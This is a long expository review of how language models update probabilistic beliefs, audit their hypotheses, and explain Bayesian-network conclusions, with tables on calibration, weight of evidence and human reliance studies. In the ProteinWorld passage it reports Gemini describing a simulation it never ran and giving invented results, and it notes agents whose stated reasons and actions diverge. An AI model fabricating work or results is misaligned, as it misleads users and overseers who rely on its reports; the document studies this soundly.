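To test updating, Filbry and colleagues needed to know the correct belief at every step. Their first task was the game 20 Questions, in which a model has to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. There is no official probability that the answer to "Does it swim?" is yes for a hippopotamus, so they asked the model about each pair of animal and question separately and combined its answers using Bayes's rule. This tests whether the model's beliefs agree with its own answers about individual pairs.

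The second task, ProteinWorld, has an external answer. A program invents eight proteins and six experiments that help tell them apart. The proteins have made-up names, so a model can't rely on memory. The prompt includes the prior and the formulas that connect the proteins to the results. In the simple version, a model can calculate the posterior with a formula. In the hard version, no such formula exists, and the usual solution is to simulate many random cases.

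Five open models took both tests without reasoning, so they had to state the probabilities immediately. Their beliefs moved far from the exact ones after a few experiments. They also used those beliefs to choose further questions or experiments, and the probability they gave to the right answer fell more than 30 percentage points below that of an agent that calculated exactly.

One example had four proteins and a single result. The exact posterior was 96.7% for one protein, 3.3% for another, and almost zero for the other two. Gemma 4 31B gave the first two 64.3% and 35.7%. It correctly ranked the first protein as most probable, but its answer implied that the result was 1.8 times as likely under that protein as under the second, when the true ratio was 29.

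When the same model could reason first, it matched the exact posterior. All three models with a reasoning mode (two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6) came close to the exact posterior on the simple version. The remaining errors occurred when a model made an arithmetic mistake or reached its length limit before finishing. The models also tended to recheck correct answers for thousands of words. Reasoning helped less in 20 Questions, where the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

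Reasoning alone failed on the hard version, which Filbry and colleagues gave to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows one case with four proteins.

| Protein | Reference answer | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
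| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

When Gemini could only reason, it correctly concluded that it needed a simulation. It had no way to run one, but it described doing so and reported invented results. Gemma 4 didn't do this. When the instructions ruled out simulation, Gemini assigned a probability of zero to two possibilities that were still open. Under Bayes's rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

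With access to Python, Gemini wrote and ran a real simulation, and its results were close to the reference. Filbry and colleagues attribute the differences to sampling noise. But the program drew a million samples per protein, which should leave an error of less than 0.1 points. The 1.4-point difference for Luminase therefore needs another explanation, such as a coarser reference calculation or a mistake in the program. Anyone with the program can look for the cause, which isn't possible with an invented simulation.

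Code largely removes the difference between the two arrangements, because software again calculates from explicit numbers. ProteinWorld's prompt also supplied all those numbers, whereas a patient's file doesn't include a table of false-positive rates. These results are therefore evidence that models can do the calculation, but they don't show whether models would start from good numbers.

### Why the studies disagree

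Earlier results were less encouraging about letting models update their own beliefs. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) took most of the updating away from the model. In their version of 20 Questions, the model proposes candidates, and the system discards any that conflict with an earlier answer, gives the rest equal probability and picks the question expected to be most informative. GPT-4o identified 93 of 100 animals this way, compared with 45 when it simply asked questions and 62 when prompted to think first. When the researchers kept the rest of the method but used GPT-4o's own updated beliefs, it identified only 25. The other five models, from the GPT, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, also did much worse with their own beliefs.

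Filbry and colleagues reran the method with the three newer reasoning models and found that it no longer gave a consistent advantage. A prompt that told the model to carry out the whole procedure internally performed just as well. But that prompt also told the model to return only its question, so a user couldn't see which animals were still possible. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs that people can inspect, even when the model does the updating.

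*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can learn people's preferences from their choices. In each of five rounds, a simulated customer picks one of three flights, and the model has to work out whether the customer cares about price, duration, stops or departure time. The researchers tested eight models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini. The best, Llama 3 70B, reached 58% accuracy after five rounds. Most barely improved after the first round, and asking them to reason step by step didn't help. The researchers then trained three small models further, either on the correct choices or on the guesses of a program that followed Bayes's rule exactly. The table gives accuracy after the first and fifth rounds, where random guessing would score 33%.

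| Model | Original | Trained on correct choices | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The program itself went from 58% to 81%. Training on its guesses worked better than training on the right answers, even though the guesses were often wrong in the early rounds. This was probably because the guesses showed the models how to stay uncertain until they had evidence. The models also improved on tasks they hadn't trained on. In a web-shopping test, Gemma's accuracy rose from 54% to 73%.

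The trained models even beat the exact program when the customers were real people. The program wrongly assumed that people always choose according to their stated preferences. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, similarly compared several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some gave nearly exact updates, but others that broke Bayes's rule often did better on the task. The researchers infer that the models' probabilities describe the world badly.

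In the lung-cancer network, a wrong update can give a more accurate answer than a correct one. Suppose the table lists the X-ray's false-positive rate as 20%, but the true rate is 5%. The exact calculation then gives the smoker with a positive X-ray a 13% probability of cancer, when the right answer is 37%. Someone who overreacts to X-rays would come closer. But they would also overreact when the table is accurate, and a reader could correct the false-positive rate in the table more easily than a person's habit of overreacting.

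Most of the conflict between the studies therefore comes from whether the assumptions behind the calculation were correct and which models were tested. In ProteinWorld the numbers were correct by design, so no other way of updating could beat the exact calculation on average, whereas Chen and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues studied cases in which the assumptions were wrong. Choudhury and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 without built-in reasoning, while most of the improvement that Filbry and colleagues found came from reasoning and code. Size may also matter, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models updated more consistently. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do these calculations better than any of those tested.

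### Making an agent record its beliefs

A research agent that works for hours forms many beliefs, which are usually hard to find in its logs. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, propose the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a set of tools that make the agent record these beliefs as hypotheses in a registry. Each entry contains the hypothesis, a prediction and a probability. After a test, the agent attaches the result to the hypothesis and gives a new probability with a reason. The registry never deletes an entry, and it rejects a verdict of "supported" if the probability is below 80% or "refuted" if it is above 20%.

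Takahara and Mizoguchi gave GPT-5.5 three questions about which crystal structures are favored in a simulation model of atoms, and why. In one run the agent recorded 16 hypotheses and either reached a verdict on each or shelved it with a reason. On another question, the agent raised its probability for a hypothesis from 45% to 83% after two tests. From these figures, a reader can calculate that the agent treated the two results together as about six times as likely if the hypothesis was true than if it was false, and can ask a specialist whether that is reasonable.

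When the same model worked with ordinary planning tools for comparison, it spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. This doesn't establish that it reasoned worse, because it had no registry in which to state a belief, and Takahara and Mizoguchi didn't compare the quality of the two agents' answers. They cite a larger analysis of agents' logs by Ríos-García and colleagues, which found that agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of cases and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only about a quarter.

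The protocol's one large gap is that the agent makes up the probabilities rather than calculating them, and also certifies that its own evidence is sound. Every hypothesis that started above 70% ended as "supported". Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have judged those hypotheses well or tested them too gently. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 81% on average, above the threshold for "supported" before any new test.

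Weaker models also used the registry less reliably. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open, and in one run GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses, ran computations and never attached a result to any of them. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding an independent auditor. The auditor could recheck every update using the existing record.

### Removing an observation to see what changes

A complete record still doesn't prove that the recorded reasons produced the belief. Gemini, for example, described a simulation that it never ran. Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate a customer's preferences from 1 to 5. Software that chose flights from those ratings generally did better than the models' direct recommendations, so the recommendations can't simply have followed from the models' stated beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* also found mismatches between models' reported beliefs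 and their decisions, although these were small for the strongest models.

One way to test this without access to the model's internals is to remove or reverse an observation and ask again. Unlike sensitivity analysis, which changes the network's numbers, this test changes only the file. The network predicts how far the belief should move. For the breathless smoker with a positive X-ray, the predictions are as follows.

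| Change to the file | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|
| No change | 24.4% |
| X-ray removed | 6.7% |
| X-ray negative | 0.9% |
| Breathlessness not recorded | 13.0% |
| Patient not breathless | 6.9% |
| Smoking history removed | 10.3% |
| Patient doesn't smoke | 2.8% |

Suppose a language model reads the full file, gives a probability of 24% and cites the X-ray report. Someone then deletes the report, and the model still gives 23%. The citation was correct, because the report exists and records a positive X-ray, but the report barely affected the probability. The model based its estimate on something else, perhaps a general association between smoking and cancer. An audit that compares citations with their sources would miss this fault. The health overviews that Agnoli and colleagues audited may have had it too.

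The size of a change in belief matters as much as its direction. Taking away a positive X-ray should divide the odds by 4.5, whatever the other evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* uses this idea to score how well a model's changes in belief follow the weight of the evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the score to the beliefs a model states and to those researchers estimate from its internal activity. In both papers the likelihoods can come from the model itself, so a model with inaccurate likelihoods could still score well.

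The test can mislead people in two ways. If a discharge letter repeats the X-ray result, deleting only the report should change nothing, so the tester has to remove every copy before concluding that the X-ray had no influence. Reversing a result can also leave a file that contradicts itself, with a negative X-ray beside a surgeon's letter about the shadow on it.

Each version of the file needs a new conversation, because the model may otherwise adjust its answer to match an earlier one. But the betting tests showed that answers from separate conversations often conflict, so one pair of answers isn't enough. The tester should ask several times with each version and compare the averages.

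Passing the test shows that the observation influenced the belief, but not that it did so through the written steps. To test a step, someone can change it, let the model continue, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. For example, replacing "the false-positive rate is 20%" with "5%" should raise the answer from 24% to about 56%. A belief network or a program passes this test automatically, because it calculates the answer from the steps. Scientist AI's natural-language explanations would need to pass it too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so there may also be fewer written steps to test.

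### Measuring calibration

A belief can respond correctly to every observation and still be too low, because the network's numbers may be wrong. The simplest way to find such errors is to group many forecasts by stated probability and compare that probability with how often the predicted event happened in each group. This table uses invented results for 200 patients.

| Stated probability of cancer | Patients | Cancers expected | Cancers found | Actual share |
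|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 1 | 1% |
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 9 | 15% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 15 | 50% |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 5 | 50% |

The third row looks worst. If the true probability were 30%, 15 or more cancers among 30 patients would occur by chance only about 1.7% of the time. But a table with four rows gives an unlikely result four chances to appear, so this is a good reason to collect more cases, not proof of a fault. The other differences could easily be due to chance. Large errors can also go unnoticed in small groups. Among 100 patients with a stated probability of 5%, anything from 1 to 10 cancers would be unsurprising.

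Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In this group, 30 of the 200 patients have cancer, so a system that gave every patient 15% would be perfectly calibrated and would tell a doctor nothing about who is ill. The *Brier score* measures both qualities together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer, and lower is better:

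$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The forecasts in the table score 0.101, and a constant forecast of 15% for everyone scores 0.128, so the system is more useful than the constant forecast despite its faulty third row. Replacing each stated probability with the actual share in its row would lower the system's score to 0.093, so poor calibration accounts for less than a tenth of the original 0.101. That correction would need testing on new patients, since the actual shares partly reflect luck.

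The outcomes also have to be known for patients at every level of probability. Doctors seldom take a tissue sample from someone with a 2% probability of cancer, so they may miss some cancers in the first row. This would make the low forecasts look more accurate than they are. Following up a random sample of low-probability patients for a year or two would give a fairer count.

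## Explaining which evidence moved the conclusion

The network gives the breathless smoker with a positive X-ray a 24.4% probability of cancer. A doctor may want to know which observation mattered most, but percentages give a misleading answer. If the doctor enters smoking first, then the X-ray, then breathlessness, the probability rises from 1.2% to 3.2%, 13.0% and 24.4%. Breathlessness seems to matter most because it adds 11 percentage points. If the doctor had entered it first, it would have added only 1.3 points.

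### Weight of evidence

Odds avoid this problem. Each of these observations multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio in any order, and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

$$10\log_{10}(\text{posterior odds}) = 10\log_{10}(\text{prior odds}) + 10\log_{10}(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

The last term is the observation's weight of evidence. Its unit is the *deciban*, a tenth of a base-10 logarithm unit. Adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by 10, adding three roughly doubles them, and a total of zero means even odds.

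| | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Running total | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | −19.3 | −19.3 | 1.2% |
| Smokes | 2.8 | +4.5 | −14.8 | 3.2% |
| X-ray positive | 4.5 | +6.5 | −8.3 | 13% |
| Breathless | 2.2 | +3.4 | −4.9 | 24% |

A total of −4.9 decibans corresponds to odds of $10^{-0.49}$, or about 0.32, which is a probability of 24%. The X-ray is the strongest evidence and breathlessness the weakest. A doctor who expected a higher probability can also see that the low prior is the reason, since it starts 19.3 decibans below even odds and the three observations add only 14.4. A negative X-ray would have counted for −9.0 decibans, so it is stronger evidence against cancer than a positive one is for it.

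Alan Turing introduced the unit at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and explained it in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which stayed secret for decades and appeared in a typeset edition in 2015. The name "ban" comes from the town of Banbury, where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, recalls in *Weight of Evidence* (Good, 1985) telling him that the method was essentially Bayes's theorem, to which Turing answered, "I suppose so". Good estimates that the smallest weight of evidence people can perceive is about one deciban, which changes the odds by a quarter.

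Good also explains why the measure should be a logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The weight of a piece of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and the posterior should depend only on the weight and the prior. Only functions of the likelihood ratio meet both requirements. If the weights must also add up, only the logarithm remains, apart from the choice of unit. Subtracting the prior from the posterior doesn't meet these requirements. A 25-point rise from 50% to 75% takes 4.8 decibans, but a 25-point rise from 75% to 100% would take infinitely strong evidence.

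Turing found a check that a reviewer can apply to any set of likelihood ratios. Among cases where the hypothesis is false, the average ratio in its favour must be 1. Of the patients without cancer, 20% have a positive X-ray, with a ratio of 4.5, and 80% have a negative one, with a ratio of 0.125. The average is 0.20 × 4.5 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 1, so these two ratios are consistent with the table.

### When the weights don't add

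Turing illustrated the sum with a man who died in his bed, whose father died of heart failure and who slept on the ground floor. Using made-up statistics, he calculated that these facts add 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans to the theory that the man also died of heart failure. The sum is valid only if the three facts are independent of each other among men who died of heart failure, and also among men who died of something else.

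Smoking, the X-ray and breathlessness meet both conditions in the lung-cancer network, because each is connected to the others only through cancer. Smoking and pollution don't meet them, so their separate weights can't simply be added. Smoking alone adds 4.5 decibans and polluted air alone adds 4.0, for a sum of 8.5, but a patient with both has a 5% risk, which is only 6.5 decibans above the prior. The sum is too high because, among people with cancer, either cause makes the other less likely. If the breathless smoker with a positive X-ray also lives in polluted air, adding all the separate weights gives a 45% probability of cancer instead of the correct 34%.

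As with two write-ups of one X-ray, the program has to calculate the weight of each observation given the earlier ones. Polluted air then adds only 2.0 decibans for a patient who smokes. The total is now right, but the shares depend on the order again. Smoking gets 4.5 decibans if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes after pollution, and neither figure is more correct. The clearest display puts the pair on a single line, "smokes and lives in polluted air: +6.5".

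### More than two hypotheses

An explanation has to name the alternative that cancer is being compared with, because "no cancer" covers many conditions and an observation can favour cancer over some of them but not others. Suppose 80% of patients with bronchitis are breathless (an invented figure), compared with 65% of patients with cancer. Breathlessness is then worth −0.9 decibans for cancer against bronchitis, even though it is worth +3.4 for cancer against no cancer.

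The weight of a symptom as evidence against "no cancer" also depends on how common each alternative is. If 10% of the patients without cancer have bronchitis and an outbreak raises that share to 50%, the proportion of this group who are breathless rises from 30% to 52%. The weight of breathlessness then falls from +3.4 to about +1.0, although nothing about cancer has changed. New observations also change how likely each alternative is, so weights measured against a group of alternatives may not add up exactly.

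Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, point out that evidence for one disease against 999 others would be hard to interpret. They propose ruling out groups of diseases in steps. An explanation might first show why the evidence favours a viral disease over a bacterial one, then compare families of viruses, and finally compare the predicted disease with its closest alternatives. Each step shows the prior and the largest weights of evidence separately, because people reason badly about a posterior that combines them. The follow-up, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), develops the idea into a fuller framework.

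Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a breast tumour that a simple classifier calls malignant. The prior and the size of the cells point slightly towards a benign tumour, but the shape of the cells points strongly towards a malignant one. They didn't test the 2019 method on readers. They note that for an opaque model someone has to estimate the probabilities behind the weights, so the explanation is itself an approximation. A belief network supplies these probabilities exactly. With either kind of model, showing only the largest weights can mislead readers, since three omitted items of 3 decibans each multiply the odds by about 8, so the display should include a line for the combined weight of everything it leaves out.

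Competition between hypotheses can also produce results that look like mistakes. Sember and Zukerman, in *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks* (1989), give an example with three hypotheses. New evidence about their causes raises the support for the first from 30% to 33%, raises the second from 38% to 46% and lowers the third from 32% to 21%. Belief in the first falls from 45% to 43%, although a reader would expect it to rise. This happens because other evidence had already almost eliminated the third hypothesis, so the first was competing only with the second, which gained more. Their program predicts what the reader will expect and gives a longer explanation only when the result is different. They acknowledge that these explanations leave out some of the interactions to stay short.

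### Following the evidence through the network

A list of weights doesn't show how an observation affects the hypothesis, which matters when several nodes lie between them. Other methods are designed to show this, or to explain the result in a way closer to how people think. They would give quite different explanations for the breathless smoker.

| Method | What the doctor sees | What the doctor can't see |
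|---|---|---|
| Direction of influence | Smoking, the X-ray and breathlessness each make cancer more likely. | How much more likely |
| Causal stories | Clean air and no cancer (68%), or clean air and cancer (21%) | Which observation mattered; the other 11% |
| Removing one item at a time | Without the X-ray, the probability would be 6.7%; without smoking, 10.3%; without breathlessness, 13.0%. | Evidence that another item duplicates |
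| Separate paths | A sentence on each path from an observation to cancer, with a word for its strength | The exact size of each effect |

The first two approaches come from *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (1990). Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about uncertain problems. In one problem, Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, which could mean a cold or an allergy to a cat. He notices small paw prints on the furniture, and then he hears a small dog barking next door. People hardly used numbers. Some traced the effect of each clue from one event to the next, but more compared whole stories about what had happened.

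Tracing gives each step a plus or a minus. The barking makes a dog more likely, and the dog accounts for the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely. That makes an allergy less likely too, which leaves a cold as the better explanation for the sneezing. The steps from dog to cat and from allergy to cold are negative, so the overall effect of the barking on the cold is positive. Anyone can check such a chain without arithmetic and would quickly spot an arrow that makes no sense. But the smoker's three plus signs would fit a 2% probability of cancer as well as a 99% one, and if one observation had a minus sign, the method couldn't show which side was stronger. Henrion and Druzdzel's version also handles only yes-or-no nodes with at most one path between any two of them.

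The other method lists the most probable stories that fit the observations. When Harry has only sneezed, a cold without a cat has a probability of 47% and an allergy without a cold 48%, so a cold is about as likely as not. The leading stories can give a good approximation. For the smoker, the top two by themselves would put cancer at 23%, close to the exact 24.4%. The method works badly when a hypothesis is spread over many improbable stories, because the display groups them as "other". Henrion and Druzdzel suggest that an improbable story that ends in death may deserve to be listed ahead of a more probable one with less serious consequences. Every story contains all the observations, so the doctor can't see which observation mattered.

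*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) presents a three-layer explanation for doctors treating injured patients. It explains a network's prediction of whether a patient's blood will fail to clot. The first layer lists the most important observations, divided into those that support the prediction and those that don't. The second shows conditions that connect the evidence to the prediction but haven't been observed directly, such as the severity of tissue injury. The third shows how each observation affects those conditions.

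The program ranks the observations by removing them one at a time and measuring how much the prediction changes. This accounts for everything else in the file, but it can miss evidence that the file contains twice. Adding each observation to an empty file would reveal such evidence but ignore how the observation interacts with the rest. Kyrimi and colleagues discuss both problems and choose removal. They test single observations instead of combinations because the number of combinations grows too fast for an emergency department.

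Sixteen clinicians tried the explanation on 10 real cases. Each saw half the cases with the prediction alone and half with the explanation as well. In 71% of the responses, the explanation included at least half of the evidence the clinician had independently called important. However, it made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.82), and none of the clinicians changed what they would do next. With the explanation, they rated the risk higher for patients who did have the disorder (p = 0.048), but this is weak evidence given how many comparisons the study made. The clinicians liked the explanation's first layer and found the third too wordy. One asked whether a lactate level of 4.5 would count against the prediction and 4.6 for it, which is a good objection to any display that sorts evidence into two lists without weights.

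*Factor arguments* are a newer method that follows each separate path from the evidence to the hypothesis. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that tests whether two paths belong in one explanation. The program calculates the effect of each path alone and of both together. If multiplying the separate effects gives roughly the joint effect, it explains the paths in separate paragraphs, and otherwise in one. For example, if an abnormal X-ray can mean tuberculosis or cancer, the absence of tuberculosis makes the X-ray stronger evidence of cancer, so the program explains the two findings together. It would also keep smoking and pollution together if the threshold for how closely the effects must match were strict enough.

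The text describes each step with a word such as "strongly", which covers every change in the log-odds between 1 and 10. With natural logarithms, that means multiplying the odds by anything from 3 to 22,000. The paths also only approximate the network's calculation. Probabilities that Sevilla and colleagues calculated from the paths differed from the standard calculation by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and tended to overstate the evidence. The order was mostly right (a rank correlation of at least 0.92), so the method is better at identifying the important paths than at estimating their strength. A fault that a doctor finds in the text may therefore not be in the network.

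Twenty-five people who worked in computing and engineering compared three kinds of explanation, and answers from 21 of them counted. Factor arguments received 27 of the 41 votes for the most helpful explanation, showing only the network before and after received 9, and the layered explanation received 5. People found factor arguments no easier to follow than the before-and-after display, but said they understood the reasoning better with them.

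### When a language model writes the explanation

Templates produce stiff prose and can't answer a doctor's follow-up questions. In *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, Keppens (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to write the explanations instead, for four small networks from law and forensics. In the first round, GPT-5.4 received the complete network and had to calculate the likelihood ratio itself, 100 times for each network.

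In one network, about a violent crime, investigators had already found traces of the victim on the suspect, and the question was how much finding traces of the suspect on the victim added to the evidence. The correct likelihood ratio was 18. In nearly half the runs GPT-5.4 gave about 390, which would have been right if no one had found the first traces. The difference is 13 decibans, almost as much as the smoker's three observations put together. One typical answer justified the higher figure by saying that the first finding made no difference once guilt or innocence was known. Such conditional independence would have made the answer correct, but it doesn't hold in this network, because contact between the two people makes both traces more likely even if the suspect is innocent.

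In another network, a juror learns after a "not guilty" verdict that the defendant had committed earlier offences. The correct ratio is 0.66, so the news slightly favours innocence, but four of the 100 runs gave 1.21, which favours guilt.

When Keppens supplied the exact ratio and the probabilities behind it, all the repeated answers were correct. The explanations also got shorter, but they weren't always enlightening. For the juror, a typical explanation correctly pointed out that earlier offences had a probability of 11% if the defendant was guilty and 17% if innocent, but didn't explain why the probabilities differed. When Keppens added figures for the influence of neighbouring nodes on each other, GPT-5.4 often found the reason. A guilty person is usually charged because there is hard evidence, but an innocent person seldom is, so a criminal record becomes a likelier reason for charging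 them.

GPT-5.4 could also correct a user. When Keppens suggested that the suspect was now 18 times more likely to be guilty, it replied that the evidence was 18 times more probable if the suspect was guilty than if the suspect was innocent, which is a different claim. The study was small and didn't test whether readers understood the explanations. It does support having software calculate the weights and a language model put them into words. Someone should still check the model's explanations, because it can give a wrong reason for a correct number.

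### A test with members of the public

Babakov and colleagues tested factor arguments on 124 members of the public, in what they believe is the largest study of its kind. The participants were recruited online and had at least a technical or community college education, but most knew little about belief networks. After a short introduction, they took a five-question quiz. Half got every answer right and another 29% made one mistake. The hardest question asked for an example of a node, and 65% answered it correctly. About 85% understood that evidence can change probabilities against the direction of an arrow, as when an X-ray result changes the probability of cancer.

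The researchers then dropped 36 people. Three had given meaningless or machine-written answers, eight had finished in under 15 minutes, and 25 had scored below 4 on the quiz. Removing careless answers is reasonable, but the low scorers may include people who tried and didn't understand. The results for the other 88 probably make the explanations look easier to understand than the public would find them.

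Each participant saw one of two car accidents from an insurance network. In one, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%, a total weight of 9.3 decibans. Participants first rated the prediction alone, then saw two factor arguments, each with a diagram, and rated the explanation.

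Most participants found the bare prediction clear and reasonably well justified, but most also wanted an explanation. They asked how much each fact had contributed and how the network had weighed facts that supported opposite conclusions, such as high medical costs and a cheap repair. Weights of evidence would show both, if the display accounted for any dependence between the facts. Participants also asked to change the facts and see the effect.

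Some people also complained that they couldn't see why the program had put certain facts in the same path, and others that the words and the pictures didn't match. The text for one path ended with the statement that the evidence "weakly raises" the likelihood of severe damage, but the diagram next to it showed that likelihood more than quadrupling. The statement described only that path, while the diagram showed the effect of all the evidence, and nothing on the screen made this clear. A running total, like the one for the smoker, would show both the effect of each path and the combined effect.

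After reading the explanation, most participants agreed that it was clear, helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust. Babakov and colleagues conclude that explanations significantly improve understanding and trust. Participants gave higher ratings after the explanation than before it, but they were answering different questions. The researchers asked about trust only at the end, so the evidence for an increase is the participants' own report of one. The study also had no comparison group that read something else of the same length.

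More importantly, nobody saw an incorrect prediction. Trust is useful only if it is higher for correct predictions than for incorrect ones, and a smooth explanation of an incorrect one might have received the same ratings. The study by Kyrimi and colleagues had the same gap, because it used only cases that their model had classified correctly. A better test would include some networks with a deliberate error, such as a medical bill counted twice, and measure whether the explanation helped people notice it.

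## Showing a recommendation, the evidence, or both

A system could tell the doctor to order a scan for the breathless smoker with a positive X-ray. It could instead show how strongly each observation counts for or against cancer and leave the decision to the doctor, or it could show both the recommendation and the evidence. The choice matters most when the system is wrong, because the doctor then has to notice the error.

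### Measuring reliance

*Over-reliance* means following a machine's conclusion when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means departing from it when it is right. Researchers usually measure each as a share:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong conclusions the person followed}}{\text{all wrong conclusions}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right conclusions the person rejected}}{\text{all right conclusions}}$$

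Suppose a system classifies 100 X-rays as positive or negative and gets 80 right. A doctor who follows 15 of the 20 wrong readings (an over-reliance of 75%) and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones (an under-reliance of 10%) makes 23 errors. A doctor who followed every reading would have an over-reliance of 100% but make only 20 errors. We can't tell from the two rates which doctor does better unless we also know how often the system is right.

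People can agree with an AI's wrong answer without relying on it, because they can make the same mistake on their own. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. On the items that the AI got wrong, people who couldn't see its answer still gave the same wrong answer 52 to 54% of the time. Only agreement above that rate can result from seeing the AI's answer, so a study needs a comparison group that works without the AI.

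Unlike either rate, the Brier score takes account of confidence, and it works for people's judgements as well as for a system's forecasts. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25, the square of 0.5.

### The argument for leaving the recommendation out

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. Miller thinks that most decision aids resemble Bluster and that more should resemble Prudence. Miller calls this second approach *evaluative AI*.

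The main problem with showing a recommendation is that it can fix people's attention on one hypothesis. The usual kind of explanation does little to help, since it gives reasons for the recommended answer and against the others. A recommendation also means that a doctor has to work out whether the machine's reasoning is sound, as well as what is wrong with the patient.

Miller argues that evaluative AI is closer to how experts think, who tend to reach a few likely explanations by intuition and then look for evidence about each. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

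Miller's example is an aid for diagnosing skin lesions, which could have any of seven causes. The aid highlights three plausible ones without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it.

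Miller proposes this for important, infrequent decisions, where a person is accountable and has time to explore, while recommendations may be better for decisions made in large numbers. Miller also concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. At a talk, all but three of more than 100 people said they would prefer Prudence, but this is weak support because people may not prefer what helps them. In research that Miller describes, people relied slightly less on a machine's wrong answers when they had to commit to their own answer first, yet they liked this arrangement least.

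A display that leaves out the recommendation still has to include the prior. In the lung-cancer network, all three observations about the breathless smoker support cancer, and together they multiply its odds by about 27. A doctor who saw only this evidence and started from even odds would put the probability of cancer at 96%. The correct figure is 24%, because the prior is so low.

Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose computing such evaluations with formal argumentation, a family of methods for working out which claims hold up given the arguments for and against them. They also imagine several models, with different sources and styles of reasoning, deliberating together. This position paper sets out a research agenda.

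### House prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable test of Miller's idea in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw a model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. Another group saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they didn't know which price it supported. The evaluative group saw the weight of evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction.

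| What people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

All three groups took about 18 minutes. Seeing the evidence for every price reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and raised under-reliance by about 7, compared with seeing a prediction. Hiding the prediction without adding evidence for the other prices made people reject far more of the model's correct answers. In a smaller follow-up, people in that group often ignored the evidence and relied on the facts about the house.

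The evaluative group's better Brier score in the last row shows that confidence matched correctness more closely in that group, but not that the group gave more correct answers. Le and colleagues scored only the confidence people placed in their chosen answer, so a wrong answer given with 40% confidence scored 0.16 and a right answer given with the same confidence scored 0.36. Someone who got every house wrong with 40% confidence would have scored better than the average of all three groups. The reliance rates are better evidence that the evaluative group gave more correct answers. If Le and colleagues calculated them as their formula states, people in that group were right about 61% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw a prediction.

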